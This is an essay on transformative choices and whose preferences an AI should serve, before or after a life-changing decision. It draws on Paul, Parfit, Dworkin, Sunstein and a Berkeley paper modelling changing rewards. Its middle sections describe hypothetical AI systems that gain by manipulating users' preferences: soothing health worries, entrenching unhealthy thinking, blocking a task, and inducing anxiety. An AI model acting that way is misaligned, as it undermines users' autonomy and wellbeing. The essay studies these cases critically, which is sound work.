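# How an AI Should Handle Choices That Would Change What a Person Wants

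## What a transformative choice is, and why it leaves an AI without clear instructions

A transformative choice teaches a person something that only the experience can teach and also changes their core preferences. Having a first child is the usual example, and emigrating can be another. The philosopher L. A. Paul brought the idea to wide attention with her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). People usually make large decisions by imagining how each option would turn out and picking the one that looks best. Paul argued that this method fails for transformative choices.

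AI researchers face a related problem because they generally try to make AI systems serve people's preferences and usually treat those preferences as fixed. But someone who asks an AI whether to have a child, or asks it to arrange a medical procedure that will alter how she thinks, may have quite different preferences once the choice takes effect. We can call her the present self before the choice and the later self after it, each with the preferences she holds at that time. If the two disagree about whether the choice was a good one, an AI that serves her preferences has to decide which self's preferences to serve.

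### Vampires and parents

Paul opens her book with a chapter called *Becoming a Vampire*. In it, you get one chance to become a vampire, permanently, through a painless bite. You would be immortal, with new senses and great strength, but you would have to drink blood and avoid sunlight. Your friends, who are much like you, have all accepted. They love it and say they would never go back. When you press them for details, they tell you that a mere human could not understand.

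You cannot fully compare life as a human with life as a vampire, because you cannot know what a vampire's life is like until you have one. Your vampire friends' enthusiasm does not solve this problem, because they now have the preferences of vampires and you have those of a human. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, adds that the bite itself may have distorted what they want.

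Paul distinguishes two kinds of change. An experience is epistemically transformative if you cannot know what it is like until you have it. Her example is the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a brilliant neuroscientist who has lived since birth in a black-and-white room and has learned every scientific fact about colour there. When Mary first sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson devised the case for a dispute about whether the physical facts are all the facts there are, but Paul uses only the gap in Mary's knowledge. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that because Mary does not know how red will look to her, she does not know whether seeing it will bring joy or fear, or how strongly she will feel it. Even if somebody promised her joy, she would not know what joy at the sight of red is like. She therefore cannot say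 how much the experience of leaving the room is worth to her.

An experience is personally transformative when it changes a person's core preferences, goals or sense of self. Many epistemically transformative experiences do not do this. In a talk published by Edge, a website on science and ideas, Paul gives the example of first tasting durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people call the king of fruits and others find repulsive. Nobody can tell you beforehand whether you will like it, but this hardly matters, since you can try it and find out. Paul reserves the phrase "transformative experience" for experiences that are both epistemically and personally transformative.

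Paul thinks that becoming a parent gives a person a new kind of experience and can change what they want. Before having a first child, a person has never seen and touched their own newborn, or lived through the exhaustion and intensity of caring for it, and Paul thinks no other experience is close enough to extrapolate from. Afterwards, many parents find that their central preferences have changed. Paul imagines a couple who could afford a child and are physically able to have one. Following the advice in guidebooks for prospective parents, they picture life with a child and life without, and choose the one they like better. Paul argues that a choice made on this basis is not rational, whichever option they choose.

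Paul's argument is about people who decide whether to have children based on what parenthood would be like for them. She does not say that having children or remaining childless is irrational. Someone who decides on other grounds, such as the environment, avoids the problem only if those grounds are strong enough to outweigh the experience, whatever it turns out to be. Several philosophers reject her premise because they think people can learn a good deal about parenthood in advance.

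### The standard rule and its missing inputs

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, has a standard rule for choosing under uncertainty. List the possible outcomes of each act. Give each outcome a value and a probability, multiply the two, add up the products for each act, and choose the act with the highest total:

Expected value of an act = sum, over its outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the act × value of the outcome)

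The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates the expected-value rule with a bet on the Super Bowl. A team has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a $100 bet on it pays $105 if it does. The expected value of betting is 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100), or $2.50, and the expected value of not betting is $0, so a person who follows the rule bets. Under a more cautious rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, the person would not bet. But switching to the cautious rule does not remove the difficulty Paul raises, because that rule also requires a value for each outcome.

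Paul accepts that an ordinary person can choose rationally with rough estimates of values and probabilities. Her complaint is that in a transformative choice, one of the values is missing. The bettor does not know whether the team will win, but she knows what $105 is worth to her. The prospective parent does not know the value of life as a parent, if that value depends on what the life is like, and better probabilities will not supply it. A contributor to The Philosophers' Magazine recalls facing spinal surgery just before turning 15. The doctor had success rates, a recovery plan and a list of side effects, but none of it conveyed what either future would be like to live. The same writer does think that lopsided figures should settle the matter, and that it would be wild to ignore them if, say, 80 per cent of the people who declined the operation died within a few years. Paul's problem is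 most serious where both options are tolerable and they differ in how the person will feel about her life.

Personal transformation makes the rule fail in a separate way, because the rule uses one set of values and the person will have different values before and after the choice. In the Stanford entry's example, a prospective parent may not think much about sleep, but the parent of a screaming infant may value it enormously. If the values shift with the choice, someone has to decide which set to use in the calculation. A blog post from Oxford University Press raises this question about adoption: should the values be those the person holds when beginning the process, or those that their possible future selves would hold?

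Anyone who uses the rule out of self-interest also assumes that whoever makes the sacrifice will collect the reward. That assumption may fail if the change is so deep that the chooser would not recognise the later self as herself. The Stanford entry reports that the philosopher Chan makes this kind of argument against Pascal's Wager, the claim that a non-believer should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Chan argues that faith would turn the non-believer into a different person in the sense that matters to self-interest, so the reward would go to someone else.

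### Big decisions

Three decades before Paul's book, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit approached the problem through personal change in *Opting*, an essay in the 1984/85 yearbook of a Berlin research institute. She compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. In a small decision, the options are the same to the chooser, like identical sweets in a bowl, so there is nothing to reason about and one just picks. *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (Oxford University Press, 2021), an introduction to her work, gives the week's grocery list as an example of a middle-sized decision. Ullmann-Margalit's subject was the big decision, which she called a case of "opting".

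A big decision in her sense is a personal decision that is likely to transform the chooser's core beliefs and desires and that cannot be taken back, and the chooser must recognise both of these features. She added that the person goes on comparing their life with the one they turned down for years afterwards. Her examples include King Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved, and a gifted youngster who must choose between becoming a concert pianist and becoming a physicist.

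By "cannot take back" she meant that if the decision has changed who the person is, reversing it may not even make sense, which is a stronger claim than that reversing it would be very hard. She wrote that one can wish to be the earlier person again much as one can wish to be a Rothschild.

Ullmann-Margalit used the term "rationality base" for the beliefs and desires by which we judge whether an act is rational. Ordinary learning changes these too, but decision theory can handle that because we can calculate a person's new beliefs from her old ones and the new evidence. Ullmann-Margalit thought a big decision changes a person more deeply, by altering how she comes to assign values and what she notices and treats as evidence. She compared this to a gestalt switch, as when a drawing of a vase suddenly looks like two faces. If Ullmann-Margalit is right, nobody can derive a person's later values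 from her present ones, and the person choosing has no access to the rationality base by which she will judge the result. Ullmann-Margalit concluded that the usual notion of rational choice does not cover such cases, but she left open whether people can still decide them reasonably.

A footnote in Ullmann-Margalit's later paper, *Big Decisions* (2006), describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs, and he did not want to become like them. He eventually had a child and became boring, exactly as he had predicted, and he was happy. His old self had preferred not to acquire his new self's preferences, but his new self approved of having them. On whether he decided rightly, she wrote, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" Correctly predicting how he would change did not settle whether he had made the right choice.

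### Ana's choice

An invented case with numbers isolates that half of the problem. Ana can undergo a cognitive enhancement, a procedure that will sharpen her thinking and also change what she cares about. It is irreversible. An AI adviser knows her well and can arrange it. Here is how each self rates the two options:

| | Declining | Accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's present self | 10 | 2 |
| The self she would become | 1 | 12 |

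Suppose the procedure is certain to work, so every probability is 1 and the expected-value rule only compares ratings. Under that rule, Ana should decline by a margin of 8 if she uses the ratings in the top row, but accept by a margin of 11 if she uses those in the bottom row.

Waiting to see how Ana feels about her choice will not help, because she will be glad of it either way. If she declines, she keeps her present preferences, and if she accepts, she becomes someone who rates accepting 12. So the AI could truthfully promise her that she will be satisfied with either choice.

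In the table, the AI knows the bottom row, which Paul would say Ana herself cannot know. Both selves also rate on a common scale, so that a 12 from one means more than a 10 from the other, though philosophers disagree about whether anyone can make that comparison. A real AI would have worse information, but the structure of the case is plausible. According to Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I*, a blog post on the same puzzle, research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that people who emigrate come to hold values closer to those of their new country. Someone considering emigration who knew of this research might well predict that she will come to like a life she does not now want.

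### Four positions an AI can occupy

What Ana's AI has to decide depends on whether it is advising her, acting on her behalf, providing the change or causing it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), the AI researcher Micah Carroll and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, ask what an AI should aim at when the preferences it serves can change, and they give short examples that fit some of these roles.

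As an adviser, the AI informs Ana and she decides, but it still has to choose what to tell her and in what order. "You will be glad you did it" and "it goes against most of what you now value" are both true, and Ana may lean towards whichever she hears first. One of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, reverses her situation. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy, but he is doing nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but if it does, he will come to dislike the life he longed for.

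When the AI acts as Ana's agent, it works under instructions she gave earlier, and it has to act on one set of preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both instructions come from Alice, and the assistant can obey only one of them.

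As a provider, the AI carries out the procedure or controls access to it. An adviser who thinks the enhancement is a mistake can say so and leave Ana free to go ahead, but a provider who refuses may have decided the matter for her, particularly if nobody else offers the procedure. Paul's Edge talk includes a similar human case, in which a man who was born deaf and has built his life around the Deaf community is considering a cochlear implant, which he can have only if somebody is willing to fit it.

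When the AI itself causes the change, it does so through its ordinary behaviour, and Ana may never be offered a choice. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI system that can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. Ullmann-Margalit's definition of a big decision does not cover this, since Bob never recognises that he is at a turning point. Her nearest term is "drifting", which describes people who change their lives through small steps and see only in retrospect how much those steps decided. It does not fully fit Bob either, because it refers to steps that people take themselves.

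One AI can hold more than one of these positions. An assistant that only advises Ana, but does so every day for a year, may become the reason she wants the enhancement.

### A model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues state the problem mathematically by modifying a standard model, the Markov Decision Process. It describes an agent that acts step by step, using the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores outcomes or actions. AI researchers use the reward function to model what a person prefers at a given time. A policy is a plan that tells the agent what to do in each situation. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, so choosing it amounts to applying the expected-value rule over many steps.

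The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds a set of cognitive states to the standard Markov Decision Process. A cognitive state includes anything about the person that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs or emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can score well in one and badly in another. The transition function covers changes in the person as well as in the world, and both can depend on what the AI does.

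An ordinary Markov Decision Process always has at least one best policy, but the new model may have none. Carroll and colleagues call a policy optimal with respect to a cognitive state if it earns the highest expected total reward when that state's reward function scores every step, including steps at which the person is in some other state. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach.

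Bob's situation is normatively ambiguous because no policy is best under both of his reward functions. Under the ordinary Bob's reward function, the AI should never show him conspiracy theories, even if he has become a believer. Under the reward function of Bob the conspiracy theorist, it should always show them, even if he has since recovered. Ana's case is ambiguous in the same way, though it has only one step and two possible policies. Declining is best by the top row of her table, and accepting is best by the bottom row.

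The ambiguity arises only when a person's present and possible future selves rank the options differently. If Ana's present self had rated accepting 11 instead of 2, both rows would favour accepting, and the AI could go ahead even though the procedure would change her just as deeply. The definition also counts every self the person could become, including selves that never come to exist. If Ana declines, nobody will ever hold the preferences in the bottom row. Someone might reasonably doubt that merely possible preferences should count, and would then find her case less ambiguous than the definition implies.

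Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the AI knows every reward function and how each action would change the person. They consider this unrealistic but also a strength of the argument, because the ambiguity remains even with this knowledge. In this respect their result is closer to the story of the boring father than to that of the vampire. They also found that retelling Bob's example with a different story but the same mathematics can make the AI's influence look desirable. So the numbers alone are sometimes not enough to determine which self the AI should serve.

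A designer has to choose an objective for the AI, and the paper compares eight candidates. Carroll and colleagues proposed two of them, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, and found rough counterparts of the other six in earlier work. Each objective corresponds to a view people hold about whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Which reward function scores the AI's actions | The view behind it |
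|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The one the person starts with | Serve what she wants now, and the AI gains nothing by changing her |
| Final reward | The one she ends up with | People judge best in hindsight |
| Real-time reward | At each step, the one she has at that step | Whoever is living through a moment should be its judge |
| Myopic reward | The current one, looking a single step ahead | An AI that ignores the future will not try to shape it |
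| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had if the AI had done nothing | People should be free to change in their own way |
| Constrained real-time reward | The same as real-time reward, but the AI must leave the course of her preferences as it would have been without it | Help people without altering them |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer has picked as correct | Some preferences, such as fully informed ones, have more authority |
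| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have; none may score the AI's policy below doing nothing | Act only where every self would be at least as well off |

"UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable". "Pareto" means that the AI picks, from the policies that pass that test, one that it could not improve for any self without making it worse for another.

Carroll and colleagues found problems with all eight objectives. Some lead the AI to influence people in ways they would have good reason to resent, and others restrict the AI so much that in many settings it may do nothing. The objectives also disagree in a case as simple as Ana's. An AI with the initial-reward objective declines on her behalf. One with the final-reward objective arranges the enhancement, because the self who results from accepting would score that choice 12, while the self who results from declining would score hers only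 10. An AI that follows ParetoUD leaves Ana as she is, because her present self rates accepting below declining, and a lower rating from any one self is enough to rule it out.

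## The view that an AI should follow the person's present wishes

The simplest answer to Ana's problem is for her AI to act on the preferences she has when the choice comes up. She rates declining 10 and accepting 2, so the AI declines. The enhanced Ana would rate accepting 12, but on this view that rating doesn't count.

### Why the present self might have the last word

The present Ana can give the AI instructions, answer its questions and refuse the procedure. The enhanced Ana can do none of this because she does not exist yet, and she never will if Ana declines. An AI that went ahead because of the 12 would override a real person's refusal for the sake of someone who would exist only because the AI went ahead.

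A person's present wishes can include concern for their future. People save for retirement because they care now about how they will live when they are old, and Ana may care in the same way about how the enhanced Ana would fare. If she does, her rating of 2 already reflects that concern, and an AI that added the later self's 12 would count the later self twice. The AI can still tell Ana everything it knows about how she would feel afterwards, and she may then revise the 2. If she hears it all and still says 2, a defender of this view thinks the AI should accept her rating. The weakness of the view is that Ana may give her later self too little weight, out of prejudice or because she cannot imagine being her, and the AI would still have to follow her wishes.

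Defenders also worry about what an AI would do to people if it aimed at anything other than their present wishes. An AI has an influence incentive when changing the person's preferences is part of the best way to score well on its objective. Carroll and colleagues show how one could arise with Alice, the woman with health problems who asked her assistant to keep her away from unhealthy food. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It ends up supporting her bad eating, and she is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this when she first asked for help. If the developers had made the assistant always serve the preferences she had then, it would seem to gain nothing by soothing her, because its success would still be measured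 by those preferences.

### Parfit's young Russian

Ana's AI acts only once, but an assistant that works for someone over many years will also receive instructions after that person's wishes have changed. The new wishes will then be the present ones, so a defender of present wishes has to say whether the AI should follow them or keep to the old ones.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a case in which following a person's earlier wishes seems to make sense. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He regards his ideals as essential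 to him and tells her that if he loses them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." She promises. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to let him revoke the document.

Parfit examines why the wife may feel that she cannot do what her husband now asks. Suppose a smoker makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. When he begs, you can refuse without thinking that he has become somebody else, because addiction clouds his judgement. Odysseus, tied to the mast, is a similar case. But nothing clouds the middle-aged Russian's judgement, and most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. The wife can think that her husband has no power to release her only if she thinks that, in some sense, he is not the man she promised. If she believes that the young man she married is gone, her promise is like a promise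 to a dead friend to look after his children, which nobody is left to waive.

Parfit can make sense of this because he thinks that a person's survival over time consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits, which can be strong or weak. He compares a person to a nation. Historians can speak of the end of medieval England without supposing that some deep further fact settles when it ended, and the wife can speak of the end of the young man in the same way. Parfit thinks his view of identity makes her reasoning more plausible, but he does not claim that it proves her right.

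By the same reasoning, an AI that held the document in the wife's place should refuse the older man. This reasoning would apply especially strongly to transformative choices, which by definition change a person's core preferences.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) accepts Parfit's account of promises for the sake of argument and tries to show that it undermines Parfit's story of the young Russian. Parfit holds that you cannot bind another person by your own promise, and that a sufficiently changed later self counts, for this purpose, as another person. But then the young Russian has no right to sign away land that his later self will inherit. This seems a serious problem for anyone who uses Parfit to defend following present wishes. When a choice changes someone more deeply, the later self is less able to cancel the earlier self's instructions, but the earlier self also had less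 right to give instructions about the later self's life.

Beck also points out that the wife will have changed over the years, which should weaken her promise. He adds that the husband, though no longer a socialist, will still have some of his memories and character traits, so he should keep some power to release her. Beck thinks nobody can say whether these effects cancel out. An AI in her position could store the instruction unchanged for decades, so it might hold the older man to it more strictly than a wife would.

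### Advance directives in dementia

People already try to bind their later selves with advance directives, which set out what medical care they want if they become unable to decide. These directives are hardest to apply in dementia, because the patient may still have wishes that conflict with the document.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Dworkin (1986) held that a patient with dementia is still the same person. He thought the difficulty was that we can consider the patient as he is now or in light of his whole life, of which dementia is only the last stage, and the two perspectives can give different answers about what is in his interest.

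Dworkin later illustrated this with a real patient. Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, got to know Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and read a mystery novel in what seemed a random order. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that before her illness, Margo signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now needs such treatment while still enjoying her life.

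Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes our interest in pleasant experiences from what he calls critical interests, which are our interests in living a life that is good as a whole by our own standards. According to *Who decides now?* (2025), an article in the student newspaper The Justice, he thinks it makes no sense to treat a person with dementia as having the right to choose for themselves, and that the person's earlier choices can help them live a "self-authored" life. This argument avoids Beck's main objection, because if Margo is the same person throughout, the directive governs her own life.

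Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors and families should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. She also argues for limits on the power of directives in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), partly because of our duties to people living with disabilities and partly because deciding in advance has shortcomings. Paul's work suggests one such shortcoming, which is that Margo had never lived with dementia when she signed and may have been wrong about what it would be like for her.

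In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska rejects a different premise, that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests. She thinks the capacity to value is what matters, which The Justice explains as the ability to care about something in a sustained and meaningful way. In her view, some patients keep this capacity even when they have lost their grasp of their life as a whole. If Margo is such a patient, her present attachments have an authority of their own, and her carers cannot treat her only as what remains of the woman who signed.

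Even if Dworkin is right about Margo, his argument does little to support having an AI enforce a person's present wishes after a cognitive enhancement. He sides with Margo's earlier self because her later self can no longer take charge of her life. Ana, however, would think more sharply after the enhancement than she does now. If she accepted it but first told her AI to ignore her later requests, Dworkin's reasoning would give the AI no reason to follow that instruction.

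### Alice's change of mind and the Anchoring Problem

Most cases an AI assistant faces will be less dramatic, like Alice asking for the fast food she had told her assistant to refuse. Hardly anyone would say that the earlier Alice no longer exists. On Parfit's account of ordinary promises, she can release the assistant from that instruction if her judgement is clear. It may be clear, since her doctor may have given her good news that morning. But if she is just hungry and tired, she is more like the smoker who begs for a cigarette. The assistant may receive the same message in both situations.

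In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Benjamin Lang considers AI advisers that learn an individual user's values and help the user live by them. Such an adviser can "drop anchor", stubbornly preserving the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon", readjusting to whatever values the user holds at the moment. Lang calls the difficulty of deciding between the two the Anchoring Problem.

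Lang's main example is a user whose adviser has recorded that he aspires to be a vegetarian. When a generous host offers him a meat dish, he asks the adviser what to do. It reminds him of his ideal, and he replies that he does not identify with it. The adviser may have misunderstood him from the start, or he may have changed his mind. He may also still believe in vegetarianism and be disowning it because he wants the meat. Lang suggests that a user who says he never held the value is probably pointing to a mistake in the record, and one who says he no longer holds it has probably changed. But a user who is fooling himself might say either.

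There is a good argument for an adviser holding to the values a user has endorsed on reflection, even when the user disavows them. Living up to a value often requires sacrifice, and the sacrifice tends to feel unreasonable at the moment of making it. An adviser that accepted every disavowal would give way exactly when the user had asked for its support. Lang therefore thinks the adviser should normally back those values.

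Lang does not think an adviser should always hold people to the values they endorsed earlier. We let people revise their wills and advance directives, divorce, and withdraw consent, and Lang takes this as a sign that nearly everyone accepts that values can really change. He also mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that it is wrong to do so. An adviser anchored to the values Huck had endorsed would have urged him to hand Jim over. But Lang also rejects chasing a person's present wishes as a blanket policy, and he proposes that the adviser and the user reason the matter out together.

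### Testing the initial-reward objective

In the model of changing preferences, following the person's present wishes corresponds to the initial-reward objective, which scores every step by the reward function the person had at the start. This resembles a common method of building AI systems, in which developers first learn a model of what people want and then train the system to do well according to that model. Carroll and colleagues argue that the objective can give the AI a reason to change people, even though it seems not to, and their counterexamples show it failing in two opposite directions.

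One failure is lock-in, in which an AI keeps a person to preferences recorded earlier, even after the person would have changed them. For example, suppose Charlie uses a therapy chatbot whose developers learned his current preferences and then trained it on simulated conversations to satisfy those preferences as well as possible over the long run. If Charlie approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. People often go to therapy to change how they see things, but the chatbot's objective gives no credit for such a change.

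A second case, based on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, shows an AI preventing a change. A human and a robot make soup together. The human enjoys both putting onions in the pot and delivering finished dishes, and a number θ between 0 and 1 is the weight she gives to onions. Doing a job makes her like it more, so each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each delivery cuts it in half. She starts at 0, caring only about deliveries and the score. While across the kitchen, she notices that she could drop an onion in the pot on her way back, which would help the team's score. If she does, θ will jump to ½, she will want to spend more time on onions, and she will make fewer of the deliveries she cared about at the start. A robot with the initial-reward objective therefore has reason to block her from ever putting an onion in the pot.

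Developers could periodically ask people about their preferences again, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that this would always help. By the time anyone asks Charlie, months of encouragement may have made him more sure of his outlook. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his preferences, he would probably ask for more of the same.

The other failure is that the AI may change the person in order to satisfy their original preferences. Carroll and colleagues give an example, which they admit is implausible, of a man who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. By his original preferences, his situation has improved from −1 to 0. But he is now anxious and short of his new target, and by his new preferences he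 rates his two units at −5.

Derek, the would-be poet, is the more serious case. His initial reward function scores a poet's life highly, so the AI should motivate him to take it up. Once he has come to dislike it, he gives each further step a score of −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because only his original ambition counts. By his current preferences, he has lost 100 after ten steps and 1,000 after a hundred. Carroll and colleagues conclude that when an AI serves the preferences someone started with, there is no limit to how badly that person can fare by the preferences they have at the time.

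The numbers are invented, and a defender of present wishes could accept part of this result. Derek wanted to be a poet even if it would not make him happy. A good friend might well have helped him start, and some people would admire him for going through with it. But by the hundredth step he has had enough, and the AI is still urging him on. The best argument for serving the present self was that she is the one who is there to give instructions and refuse. That person is now Derek the unhappy poet, whom the AI is ignoring.

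### Asking to be guided by one's later wishes

A defender might reply that the model leaves out some of what people want. Charlie may like his present outlook and still want help in questioning it, and Derek may want to be a poet only for as long as he can bear it. Carroll and colleagues agree that this is a limitation. In their model, people cannot directly express preferences about how their own preferences should change, which they call meta-preferences. They suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another. With that addition, an AI could serve Charlie's present wishes by helping him change some of them.

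But a person's present wish may be to defer to her later self. Suppose Ana tells her AI to do whatever she will want afterwards. To obey, it must consult preferences she does not have yet, and those depend on what it does. Since she will be glad of whichever option it picks, either one fits her instruction.

The AI could break the tie by choosing the self who will be more satisfied, which means accepting. This assumes that both selves rate their satisfaction on the same scale. It also brings back the incentive to influence Ana, because the AI can now score well by making her easy to please, as she has told it to do.

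Ana presumably did not mean that. Lang notes that someone who wants to lose twenty pounds does not want to lose them by any means necessary, and that a person's aspirations should include conditions on how to reach them. Ana might say that her later wishes count only if she arrives at them with a clear head, or without pressure from the AI. The AI would then be following her present wishes about which changes to respect, so the view still seems defensible.

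However, she may change her mind about those conditions too. Lang considers letting users choose the method by which their adviser accepts or rejects changes in their values, and finds this self-defeating. If a user wants to replace the method, the adviser has to use the old method to decide whether the replacement is valid, and if it approves, it gives up the method that justified its approval. Lang concludes that developers cannot leave this question to the user, and that an adviser needs some account of how values change that does not come from the user's preferences. An AI meant to follow only a person's present wishes would therefore still need at least one standard from somewhere else.

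## The view that an AI should follow the preferences the person will have afterwards

Derek became miserable because his AI kept serving an ambition he had lost. On one view, an AI should avoid this by acting on the preferences a person will have after a choice changes what they want. For Ana, that seems to mean arranging the enhancement, since the enhanced Ana would rate accepting it 12 and declining it only 1.

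### Why the later self might be the better judge

The later self has to live with the result. If Ana accepts at thirty, her present preferences may last only a few more weeks, until the procedure, while the enhanced Ana may live another fifty years. It seems odd to let the preferences she holds for those few weeks settle how the fifty years should go.

The later self also knows what the new life is like. Paul argued that a person facing a transformative choice cannot assign a value to a life she has never experienced. The enhanced Ana has experienced it, so she does not have to imagine how good it is.

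People already rely on this kind of knowledge when they take advice from others who have made the same choice. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman imagines a box that many people have opened. They all report an amazing experience unlike anything they had expected, are glad they opened it, and seem to lead fuller lives. Harman thinks you can know that the experience is worth having, and rationally decide to open the box, without any idea of what the experience is like. She says the same of Cecile, an invented woman who cannot picture the devotion or the exhaustion that parents describe, but who can ask parents, and people who have lived long lives without children, what they have found valuable. An AI adviser could gather such reports on a far larger scale and use other people's later judgements to predict Ana's.

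However, the later self has lived only one of the two lives. Sebo and Paul point out in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that once you have chosen, you can value the life you got, but you still cannot accurately value the lives you turned down. The enhanced Ana remembers being unenhanced, which gives her an advantage over the present Ana. But she does not know how her old life would have gone over the next fifty years, so her rating of 1 for declining covers years she never lived through.

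### Better off "as judged by themselves"

A similar question arises in public policy about "nudges", which steer people's choices without taking any option away. Automatic enrolment in a pension plan is a nudge if employees can opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who made the case for nudges, say a good one should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) asks whether this refers to people's judgement before the nudge or after it.

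Often it makes no difference whether an AI follows a person's earlier or later preferences. A man with heart disease who keeps forgetting his pills wants his doctor's text reminders in advance and is glad of them later. But Jonathan's preferences change. He enjoys talking on his phone while driving and has no wish to stop, until a set of vivid warnings puts him off. Afterwards he is glad he stopped and cannot imagine why anyone would take such a risk. Most of us would side with the later Jonathan, so his case supports following the preferences a person has afterwards.

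Mary's case is harder. If she is automatically enrolled in a cheap Bronze health insurance plan with limited coverage, she prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. If she is automatically enrolled in an expensive Gold plan, she prefers Gold. Sunstein also describes Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure about an operation. If his doctor recommends it and stresses how much he stands to lose without it, he agrees. If the doctor recommends against it and stresses how much he stands to lose by having it, he follows that advice too.

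Mary and Thomas will think themselves better off whichever way someone nudges them, so we cannot use their later judgement to choose between the nudges. Sunstein thinks the standard is still useful because it rules some nudges out. If an employer rearranges the cafeteria so that people choose salad, and they dislike the salad, the nudge has failed. To choose between Mary's two worlds, he would look directly at her welfare, or at what well-informed people pick when they choose actively. He is uneasy about approval that a nudge has produced, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

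Mary had no firm view about insurance to begin with, and she loses little by acquiring one. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, consider the same problem in life-changing experiences, where far more is at stake. They argue that the standard gives no single answer for these decisions either, because people might be happy with their choice whatever they choose. They think comparing welfare directly might give an answer, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be measured on the same scale.

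An AI adviser is in much the same position as Thomas's doctor. It cannot look up what Thomas will want after hearing its advice, because that depends on what it advises.

### Why Ana approves either way

Telling the AI to follow Ana's later preferences has the same defect, because she will be glad of whichever option it picks. Her later preferences depend on whether the AI arranges the enhancement. If we conclude that it should arrange the enhancement because the enhanced Ana will be glad of it, we have already assumed that it will do so.

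A defender could say that the AI should always follow the preferences of the self who has gone through the change. But the AI would then nearly always have a reason to favour change, because people tend to adjust to what has happened to them. This rule also fails when more than one change is possible. Sebo and Paul suggest a case in which you now want one child but expect to prefer having none if you stay childless, and to prefer twins if you have twins. Parents of one child and parents of twins have both gone through the change, and each would endorse the family they have.

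Sebo and Paul also note that many parents come to prefer having had their particular child. Nobody can have this preference beforehand, because there is no particular child to prefer. If the couple had conceived a few months later, they would have had a different child and would presumably feel the same about that one. So the preference is strong and sincere, but a similar one would have supported almost any decision that led to a child.

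Harman, who defends relying on parents' testimony, agrees that this attachment can mislead. She thinks a mother can reasonably be glad that her child exists even if her own life would have gone better without the child. So when a parent tells Cecile "I'm glad I did it", Cecile does not yet know whether parenthood made that person's life better. Harman suggests asking people what they base their judgement on, which she thinks can reveal whether attachment has distorted it. She thinks testimony about the value of a life is still generally worth trusting.

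Relying on predicted approval looks most dangerous when one person decides for another, as an AI would if it acted as Ana's agent. In *Transforming Others* (2015), the philosopher Dana Howard examines parents who justify a decision by thinking "you'll be glad I did it". One of her cases is a story from A. J. Liebling about an old clown of the Fratellini family. When the clown was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically, and the clown later blessed his father for it.

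The father could have predicted this gratitude, but hardly anyone would think it justified what he did. Howard argues that he considered only how his son would feel on one path, when a boy with sound legs would very likely have been glad of them too. Howard concludes that predicted attitudes can help to justify a decision only if the person deciding considers all the relevant possible futures. Ana's AI therefore can't cite the enhanced Ana's approval without also mentioning the approval it would get by declining. That is a fairer way to reason, but because Ana would be satisfied either way, it gives the AI no rule for choosing.

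### Briggs's proposal

The philosopher Rachael Briggs has suggested a way to limit which preferences count in judging a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proposal favors the preferences a person actually has over those they would have had on another path, but does not favor present preferences over future ones. If Ana declines, the enhanced Ana never exists, so nobody actually holds her low rating of declining.

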